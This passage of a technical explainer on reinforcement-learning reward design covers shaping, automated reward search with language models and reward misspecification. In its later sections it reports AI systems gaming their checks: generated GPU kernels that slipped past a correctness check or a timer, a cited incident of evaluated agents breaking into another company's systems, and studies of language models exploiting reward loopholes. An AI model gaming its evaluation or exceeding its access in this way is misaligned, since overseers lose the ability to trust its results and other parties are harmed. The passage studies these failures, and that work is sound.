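The bottom row shows that the plant will break its agreement with the grid operator almost half the time. It also shows the likely reason, that the policy had almost no training on the command and barely responds to it. The annual total does not reveal this failure, because the policy saves more than €5,000 over a year and the ten grid requests reduce that by only €30.

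The report should give the number of occasions that meet the requirements as well as averages, because a policy that alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5) but fails every day. After retraining, it should also list the cases that used to succeed and now fail. CounterPlay completed far more of the difficult scenes than the original policy, but it failed about 5% of those that the original had completed.

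## Helping the policy learn: shaping terms and automated reward search

A reward can describe the requirements correctly and still be almost impossible to learn from. Suppose the invented cooling plant earns €50 for every two-hour grid request in which it stays below its power limit throughout, and nothing otherwise. A request lasts eight steps. If an untrained policy acts at random and stays below the limit on one step in five, it will succeed on all eight about once in 390,000 requests. Until the first success, every return is zero, even for a near miss, and the policy-gradient update changes nothing because it multiplies by the return.

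*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards given only on success with the benchmark's hand-written rewards, which score partial progress, on 12 simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, such as plugging in a charger. On average, policies completed the tasks 17% of the time with the success-only rewards and 74% of the time with the hand-written ones.

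### Collecting a progress bonus by going in circles

Engineers can help a policy learn by adding shaping terms, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress that has no value in itself. To encourage the plant's policy to cool the concrete floor slab the night before a hot day, an engineer might add €10 for every degree the slab cools. The policy can then collect this reward repeatedly by cooling the slab by a degree, letting it warm up, and cooling it again. If each round uses 30 kWh of electricity, costing €6, the policy gains a net reward of €4 per round while the electricity bill rises.

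The learning algorithm is working correctly here. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the algorithm.

Subtracting €10 for every degree the slab warms nearly fixes the problem, and a small correction for discounting makes the fix exact.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published the exact version in 1999. The engineer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that rates how promising each situation $s$ is. For the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the shaping term is

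$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

and training adds it to the ordinary reward for that step. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the shaping terms is

$$\left(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right) + \left(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right) + \left(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\right)$$

Every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a run of $T$ steps, the sum therefore collapses to

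$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect its starting situation, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. Likewise, the return from any later step $s_t$ onward shifts by $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the policy does next, so the best action in each situation also stays the same.

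For the plant, let $\Phi$ be €10 for each degree that the slab is below 24 °C, with $\gamma = 0.999$. A policy that takes six hours (24 steps) to cool the slab from 23 to 22 °C and let it warm back to 23 °C collects

$$10 \times (0.999^{24} - 1) = -0.24$$

euros in shaping terms. Leaving the slab at 23 °C for six hours gives exactly the same €−0.24. Going in circles now earns nothing extra and still costs €6 of electricity.

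The shaping term helps because the policy gets its reward as soon as the slab cools instead of the next afternoon. The ideal potential would be the highest return the plant can still earn from each situation. The shaped reward would then average zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so the policy could learn to choose by looking one step ahead. In practice the engineer has to guess the potential. If cooling the slab by one more degree saves about 50 kWh the next afternoon, €10 per degree is a reasonable guess.

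### Conditions for the proof

The potential must be zero whenever a run truly ends. Suppose a robot's run ends when it parks at one of two docks. The first dock earns 5 and the second earns 3, but the engineer's potential wrongly rates the first at 1 and the second at 4. If the final potential stays in the sum, the first dock totals 6 and the second totals 7 (ignoring discounting and the shared starting potential), so the shaped reward favors the worse dock. If the final potential is zero, the totals are 5 and 3, and the bad guess can only slow learning.

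Runs cut off for convenience, like the plant's at midnight, need to keep their final potential. At the cut-off, training adds the critic's estimate of future reward. The critic is trained on shaped rewards, so its estimate is already lower by $\Phi(s_T)$, which cancels the final potential. Setting the potential to zero at midnight would leave that reduction in place and in effect penalise the plant for having a cold slab.

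The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the return. If the engineer omits the factor and uses $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, each step gains a hidden reward of $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$. For a slab one degree below 24 °C, this is a cent per step, but the discounted total reaches €10 if the slab stays at that temperature.

The tokamak reward of Xing and colleagues, which credits each step with the position error it removes, has this form without the discount factor. The omission is useful because the formula is the whole reward there, not an addition to one. With the discount factor, every policy would have had practically the same return over a long run, so there would have been nothing to learn.

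The potential may depend only on the state, and its formula must stay fixed. If the plant runs indefinitely, the potential must also be bounded so that $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The proof guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but not that training will find it. If the potential assigns too high a value to a cold slab on mild days, training can waste much of its limited budget on overcooling. Shaping terms that don't meet the proof's conditions can change which policy is best. Engineers can test for some of these errors before training.

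### Tuning by trial and error

Most engineers tune their shaping terms by trial and error instead of deriving them from a potential. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked whether a reward tuned this way suits the task in general or only the algorithm it was tuned with.

The test environment was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and the policy can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take one of nine values, and 5,196 reward functions remained after the plainly wrong ones were removed.

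Booth and colleagues trained ten policies with every reward function under each setting of Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the value of each action. They ranked the reward functions by the true objective and compared the rankings between settings. To compare four algorithms, they used 107 reward functions written by human experts. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

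| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

One of the reward functions gave 0.1 at each step when the policy was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 at every other step. In a retest with 1,000 trials per setting, training with a discount factor of 0.8 produced about 94,000 steps without hunger out of a possible 400,000, while training with a discount factor of 0.99 produced about 13,000.

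These correlations are very low, but two things probably lower them. Changing the discount factor also changes which behaviour has the highest return, so the first three rows reflect more than differences in learning. Ten trials per reward also leave a lot of noise. In the first round, one expert's reward scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. In a retest with 30 trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was still large, but much of the original difference was luck. The learning-rate row is a cleaner test because the learning rate does not change which behaviour has the highest return, and even there the rankings barely agree.

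Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, though most were students. They tried about four reward functions on average. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid, usually when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty, but the best policy under that reward has the agent stay at the water and drink forever.

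Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet, since one algorithm is enough and the participant may have been using another. Some losses were still large. One participant abandoned a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN for one that averaged 1,031.

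Almost everyone (97%) added shaping terms, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective. With PPO and A2C, the plain objective was the best of all 107 rewards. It therefore makes sense to try the plain objective first, and to retest any shaping terms after changing the algorithm or the discount factor.

### Language models that write the reward

Trial and error is easy to automate if something can judge the results. The search looks for the reward function

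$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces with reward $R$, and the fitness $F$ measures how well that policy does the job. For the cooling plant, $F$ could be the negative of the undiscounted daily cost in euros, while $R$ contains whatever shaping terms make training work. An unsafe shaping term then does limited damage, because the search rejects it if the resulting policy costs more.

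Early searches tried every reward on a grid or evolved short formulas. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model write the reward as a program:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
2. The system trains a policy with each of them.
3. It measures every policy's fitness and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
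4. It gives the model a summary of how each term in that reward changed during training.
5. The model writes a new batch based on that summary, and the loop repeats.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods of this kind, shows one such round for a robot arm learning to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none, so running without errors is weak evidence that a reward function is good.

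*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on six simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a success-only reward and 1 is the benchmark's hand-written reward. Eureka averaged 1.46, and the paper's own method, also called R2E, averaged 2.49. A cabinet-opening task with a very weak hand-written reward inflates both averages. Without that task, Eureka averages 1.13 and R2E 1.36. On one of the other tasks, which involves a robot hand, Eureka did worse than the hand-written reward.

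In Eureka, each new batch of rewards builds only on the best reward of the previous round, so if a round goes badly, the search continues from a worse starting point. R2E addresses this by keeping the five best rewards found so far and basing new ones on them.

Individual results also vary a lot. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average generated reward fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. Choosing the top scorer from many runs brings back the optimizer's curse. With 40 equally good policies, it inflates the top score by an average of about 2.2 standard deviations of the random error. Chang and colleagues correct for this by retraining with the winning reward on five new random seeds before reporting a result.

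Eureka also needs someone to supply $F$, which Cardenoso and Caarls consider its main limitation. In their system, a language model derives the performance measures from a written description instead. This saves work, but it means the model's output determines what counts as good performance.

### Searches judged by a vision model

A robot that throws a package at the target can have the same success rate as one that delivers it. Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to detect such differences from video. A model that can process both images and text splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each. After the policies are trained, the model uses recordings of each one to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score. The search keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the model uses the explanations to revise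 both the subtasks and the code.

In one run, a simulated humanoid had to push a package with both hands but leaned its torso against the box instead. In response to the weak hand contact, the model added a term equal to the lesser of the left-hand and right-hand contact, and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by that term. Pushing the box without both hands therefore earned no reward for moving it forward. The policies already delivered the box early in the search, but their alignment with the instruction scored only 0.30 out of 1 at that point. The alignment score reached 0.68 by the end, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

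| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks: success | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | 4 humanoid tasks: success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Most of the gain came from video analysis. On two tasks that Lee and colleagues studied in detail, adding it to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the instruction into subtasks raised success to 1.0 but hardly changed alignment. Success also rose with the number of candidate rewards per round, from 0.20 with one to 1.0 with eight.

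In these results, GPT-5 judged the videos during the search, and GPT-4.1, from the same company, produced the alignment scores. No person rated alignment. If both models miss the same fault, the scores will not reveal it.

The method in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also learns from video, but it keeps every earlier attempt in a tree so that the search can return to a promising one. Human raters preferred its policies in 51 to 63% of pairwise comparisons with other methods, though 51% is close to chance if they had to pick one of the two. The gains were clearest on unusual movements. When a four-legged robot was told to canter, 70.5% of its steps were correct, compared with 0.8% using Eureka, though one older method did just as well. The researchers also ran a trotting policy on the physical robot.

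### The BIRD benchmark

Each of these teams tested its method in its own setting, which makes the results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a common benchmark called BIRD. It rebuilds 14 published methods from shared parts and compares six of them: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R*, CARD and RDA. The first five have access to benchmark scores during the search, while RDA relies on video alone.

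The comparison covers 21 simulated tasks:

- ten for a robot arm (Meta-World)
- five standard movement and balance tasks (MuJoCo)
- four in which a robot arm assists a patient (Assistax)
- walking and crawling for a humanoid (HumanoidBench)

Each search except CARD's had five rounds of eight rewards and trained one policy per reward, 40 in total. CARD trained four policies and ran only on the first two groups. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and judged the videos for RDA. On the humanoid tasks, one search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

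REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently outperformed the rest. CARD had only a tenth of the training and did worse, but by less than that difference suggests. Eureka, REvolve and R* had half as many candidates per round as in their original papers, so the ranking may not hold with more candidates.

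Later rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and the model mainly adjusted the weights instead of trying a different structure. The searches found better policies without rediscovering the reward formulas that the designers supplied with the simulators. In the BIRD experiments, the distance between the generated and supplied rewards did not generally shrink from round to round, and it hardly predicted performance.

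### Thirty design choices, four clear improvements

The BIRD team then took 30 details of these methods and switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They tested them on nine tasks with five searches per combination. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the saved version of each policy that earned the highest return under its own reward, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
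- using task success as the fitness
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

The other 26 choices did not clearly help. They include giving the model the simulator's source code and reporting on each reward term separately, both central features of Eureka. With only nine tasks, the test could easily miss small benefits. It could also show a benefit that isn't real, since even if all 30 choices were useless, about one would look helpful by chance.

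A modest search over such choices was still worthwhile. Starting from RDA, BIRD tested 24 variants on four robot-arm tasks and settled on ERA-U, which adds five choices to RDA. One discarded addition checked that each reward gave a scripted expert more than a random policy, but it rejected none of about 600 rewards. ERA-S differs from ERA-U only in selecting rewards by the benchmark's own measure instead of by video. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and the order held after every task used during development was removed.

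### Human ratings of the trained policies

To check whether higher scores meant better behaviour, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged completion (whether the policy did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so the way they expected). The table shows how closely their ratings followed the benchmark scores. A value of 1 means the ratings and scores gave the same order, and 0 means they were unrelated.

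| Tasks | Clips | Completion and score | 95% interval | Naturalness and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo (simple movement) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | not rated |
| Assistax (patient care) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench (walk, crawl) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | almost all ratings at the minimum |
| All | 257 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.47 |

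A low correlation does not show whether the raters or the benchmark scores were wrong, and the likely source of error differs between the two task groups with the lowest correlations. In the patient-care tasks, the raters scored completion higher than the benchmark did (0.45 against 0.24). The arm reached the patient and looked plausible, but the camera often could not show whether the tool touched the right spot. In the humanoid tasks, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark did (0.10 against 0.33), because the simulator's built-in reward gives credit for upright forward motion that neither rater would call walking.

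The humanoid results cast the most doubt on published rewards. Nine of the 67 trained policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The walkers flailed their limbs. To check whether training caused this, the BIRD team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backward and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The problem is therefore in the reward formula, and a better learning algorithm would not fix it.

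In the patient-care tasks, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate reward in the same benchmark, which was meant to represent the patient's preferences. At one point the policy pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Simulated contact forces can spike unrealistically, so this does not predict the force a real robot would exert. But a reward under which such a policy scores well is not safe to use near people.

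Two raters are enough to show that high-scoring policies can behave in ways nobody wants, because anyone can see that a robot hopping backward is not walking. The hand-written policies also support this conclusion, and that evidence does not depend on the ratings.

Of 75 clips that the two raters scored high on completion, 11 (15%) were low on naturalness. This figure does not estimate how common the problem is in automated search generally, because the team picked the clips to cover a wide range of scores. Both raters also work in the field and knew the purpose of the study, so their ratings are not enough to show what other people would accept. They had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 and 0.54, respectively.

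The ratings also complicate Lee and colleagues' claim that video feedback keeps policies close to the instruction. In the BIRD study, no method produced consistently successful and natural behaviour on the patient-care or humanoid tasks, including RDA and ERA-U, which both use video. However, the two studies used different humanoid tasks, and in the BIRD study people judged the behaviour. For weak and middling policies, the video model's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human ratings were. For the highest-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. A search guided by such a model may therefore not reliably distinguish good policies from very good ones.

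## How a policy exploits a flawed reward

The humanoids in the BIRD study flailed because their reward gave credit for upright forward motion, whether or not it was walking. Rewards can go wrong in several other ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, changing a weight helps when a term counts too much or too little in the reward, but not when the term relies on a meter that misses half the equipment.

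### Five causes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three errors in the reward formula: wrong weights, a wrong measure for the right concept, and a measure that covers too little. Two other kinds of error lie outside the formula, in the simulator and in the measuring equipment. The table gives an invented example of each for the cooling plant.

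| Cause | Error | What the policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The reward charges €0.20 per compressor start instead of €2 | Start a compressor to save 5 kWh (€1), at a real cost of €2 |
| Wrong measure for the right concept | Discomfort depends on the average temperature of all rooms | Keep half the rooms at 19 °C and half at 27 °C, which averages 23 °C |
| Measure that covers too little | The meter records the compressors but not the pumps | Run the pumps hard to spare the compressors |
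| Simulator fault | The simulated concrete stays cold for days | Cool the concrete on Sunday for a hot Thursday |
| Interference with the measurement | Missing readings count as zero discomfort, and the policy can restart the sensors | Restart the sensors whenever the rooms get hot |

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that learn to summarise programs and are rewarded for using the same words as a reference summary. This reward measures wording better than meaning. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a city monitors traffic speed only on its highways, so a policy can raise its reward by pushing congestion onto local streets.

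Training exposes faults in the simulator. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they collected the reward without flying. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the Tartu study, early policies took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the team limited the friction between tyres and road.

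Interference with the measurement, also called reward tampering, occurs when the policy corrupts whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that stores the number. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a milder case, in which a robot exploited a learned reward by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. They consider the line between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects appeared in the recorded state of the system.

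### The car that never merges

A wrong measure can be hard to spot because it often looks right in ordinary operation. Suppose twenty cars are on the road and one of them has to join a highway from a ramp. A policy controls that car, and its reward is the mean speed of all twenty. If the car merges, the others brake a little and all twenty average 25 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the other nineteen can do 29 m/s, and the mean is

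$$\frac{19 \times 29 + 0}{20} = 27.55$$

The policy therefore earns more by never merging. Stopping the car raises the mean as soon as the other cars drive faster than 25 × 20/19 ≈ 26.3 m/s, so they need to gain only about 1.3 m/s each, not 4 m/s. With a hundred cars, a gain of about 0.25 m/s each would be enough.

The drivers want a short journey. In the next table, each car has 1 km to travel and the run ends after five minutes.

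| | Car merges | Car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 25 m/s | 27.55 m/s |
| Travel time, nineteen other cars | 40 s | 34.5 s |
| Travel time, merging car | 40 s | 300 s, without arriving |
| Mean travel time | 40 s | 47.8 s |

A stationary car removes its own 25 m/s from the total, which lowers the mean speed by 1.25 m/s however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing. The other nineteen cars save about 105 seconds in total, so a short wait for a gap in the traffic could improve both mean speed and mean travel time. If the wait gets long, mean travel time gets worse even though mean speed is still higher.

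Pan and colleagues observed this behaviour in a traffic simulator in which most cars followed a standard model of human driving. Policies with small networks made the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped those cars, which raised both the average speed and the average travel time.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues deliberately designed nine flawed rewards, including the one for the merging car. Skalse and colleagues believe this was the first peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking. For each reward, Pan and colleagues defined a true objective, trained policies on the proxy, and scored them on both. They mainly varied the size of the policy networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator.

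| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Cause | Lowered the true objective? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces travel time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Covers too little | Yes | Yes |
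| Epidemic | Penalty for illness too small | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

Performance on the true objective fell as the networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards. This happened with only one of the four rewards that had wrong weights, compared with three of the four that used a wrong measure. Nine hand-built cases are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a term with too little weight still pushes the policy in the right direction.

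In four cases the change was sudden. Above a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped because the policy had switched to a different behaviour, such as stopping on the ramp. Engineers who first test a reward on a small policy may therefore miss a flaw that only a larger policy can exploit.

Precision of control and length of training mattered as well as network size. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists that proxy as harmless because larger networks did no damage. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which of these factors is increased and by how much.

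Two of the five cases are more debatable than the merging car, because whether the policy failed depends on which objective the researchers called true. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. For patients with diabetes, larger networks lowered the health risk but used more insulin. The true objective here was the patient's expected cost. At the paper's prices, one emergency visit ($1,350) costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin ($0.32 each), and the extra insulin still cost more than the visits it prevented. A doctor might well prefer the larger network's treatment.

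A proxy can also correlate well with the true objective and still fail. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but mostly still high, and it was negative only for speed in the merging task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that, in the same kind of traffic, higher average speed clearly correlated with shorter travel times when the controlled cars drove much like people. Training changes how a policy behaves, so a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards.

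### When a proxy cannot be hacked

If a high correlation isn't enough, it is natural to ask what would be. Skalse and colleagues answer this for the strictest case, in which no improvement in the proxy could ever make the true return worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy return. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies with

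$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true return. Their theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Within that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

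Their cleaning robot example shows how demanding this is. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Under that condition, leaving out the kitchen never reverses a ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

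That protection disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare two plans under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen:

| Plan | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic every day, nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Attic on 90% of days, kitchen every day | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first plan has the higher proxy return and the lower true return.

The general reason is that an expected return is a weighted sum,

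$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a)$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If two rewards weight these visits differently in a way that affects the ranking of policies, some small change in the visits raises one sum and lowers the other. A policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It also assumes that the set of policies contains at least one policy together with every small adjustment of it. The theorem still applies if the set excludes bad policies or allows only nearly deterministic ones. A plain-language summary on the Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds that the same holds for policies close to a given base policy.

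The exception is a finite list of policies, such as five fixed control programs from which an engineer picks one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on such a list behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy exists that differs from the true reward. The Alignment Forum summary explains why this rarely helps. An engineer can get such a proxy by changing the true reward very slightly, but must already know the true reward to do so. Training a neural network also adjusts probabilities in small steps instead of choosing from a list.

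In practice, almost every reward is hackable. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping is harmless because the ranking of policies stays the same. Omitting humidity from the cooling plant's reward is harmful if tenants care about humidity and the policy can affect it separately from temperature.

The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it shows only that the reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that training will go from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would ignore that. The two policies may also differ only trivially. Nearly every reward fails the test, so an engineer can't use it to tell which of two drafts is better.

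Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser definition for this reason. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. For the merging car, the base policy is the standard model of human driving, and stopping on the ramp clearly counts as hacking. They also use the definition to justify regularisation, which keeps the new policy close to the base policy.

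A weakness of this definition is that it depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is the cooling plant's current controller, and that controller is very poor, a new policy could exploit a badly placed thermostat and still not count as hacking, because it leaves the tenants slightly better off than before.

### Red lights and stop signs in the Tartu study

A count of failures does not measure reward hacking, as the Tartu study of August 2026 shows. The team tested its policies in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own scoring rules, and then examined 110 red-light violations individually.

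In about 16% of them, the car used the oncoming lane to get past the light. The training simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalised a car for touching the line while it was red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car that drove around it was not penalised.

The other 84% or so happened when the light changed from green to yellow to red after the car had passed the line. CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it is past the line, but the training penalty had no such rule.

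Only the detour through the oncoming lane is reward hacking, because the car avoids the penalty while doing exactly what the penalty was supposed to prevent. A car that crosses on green and carries on is following the rule used in training, which differs from the benchmark's rule. Counting all 110 violations as reward hacking would overstate the problem about sixfold.

A larger red-light penalty would not have stopped the detours, because a car in the oncoming lane avoids the whole penalty whatever its size. Raising the penalty makes the detour more attractive, and the team already ran these tests with the highest red-light weight used in training. The team suggests adding a penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red. Depending on how they define it, this could also bring training closer to CARLA's rule.

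A policy does not always exploit a loophole in its reward. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights in the same benchmarks, although the Tartu team believes that Gigaflow's simulator handled traffic lights in a very similar way. Nobody has explained the difference, which may come from the maps, the size of the network (Gigaflow's was about ten times larger) or the amount of training.

The stop signs are a different matter, because the reward had no term for them at all. The map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so the team deliberately left out a penalty for driving over the line. In CARLA the policy then committed many stop-sign violations, of which the team reviewed 117:

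- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had learned to avoid collisions, and stopping was useful only for that purpose. To test whether the lines influenced the policy, the team built 63 scenes in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in one of the 63 scenes.

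When the reward has no term for a rule, the policy ignores the rule instead of looking for a loophole, because nothing in training depended on it. Engineers can test for this by removing the cue for the rule and checking whether the policy's behaviour changes. Other desired behaviour may appear by accident, but not dependably. With no reward for giving way to pedestrians, the policy stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing.

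### Code that earns reward for speed or passed tests

A computer can score a program automatically by running it and checking the result. Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and recommend using execution, such as compiling the code and running its tests, as the main reward wherever possible. But a program can pass its tests and still be insecure or hard to read. The program may also run on the same machine as the code that scores it, so it could interfere with the scoring in ways that a chiller could not.

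In a well-known case from February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote and improved GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one of the supposedly fast kernels was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system used evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, but any search for a high score can find the same kind of flaw.

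A similar problem appeared later that year with CUDA-L1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to speed up kernels. The CUDA-L1 paper reports that some of the model's programs moved their work to a parallel queue that the timer did not cover. The timer stopped before the work was finished, so the programs appeared much faster than they were. The correctness check worked in this case, but the speed measurement was flawed.

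Engineers may not be able to fix such loopholes as fast as new ones appear. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites an August 2026 report by Anthropic that new loopholes in Anthropic's training environments had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. The paper also cites a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems, as a sign that engineers cannot close every loophole in advance.

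### When hacking takes over during training

Deng and colleagues studied how long training can run before a model mostly exploits a loophole left in its reward. They trained two small language models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) on programming problems, in 325 runs that took about 9,000 GPU-hours. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

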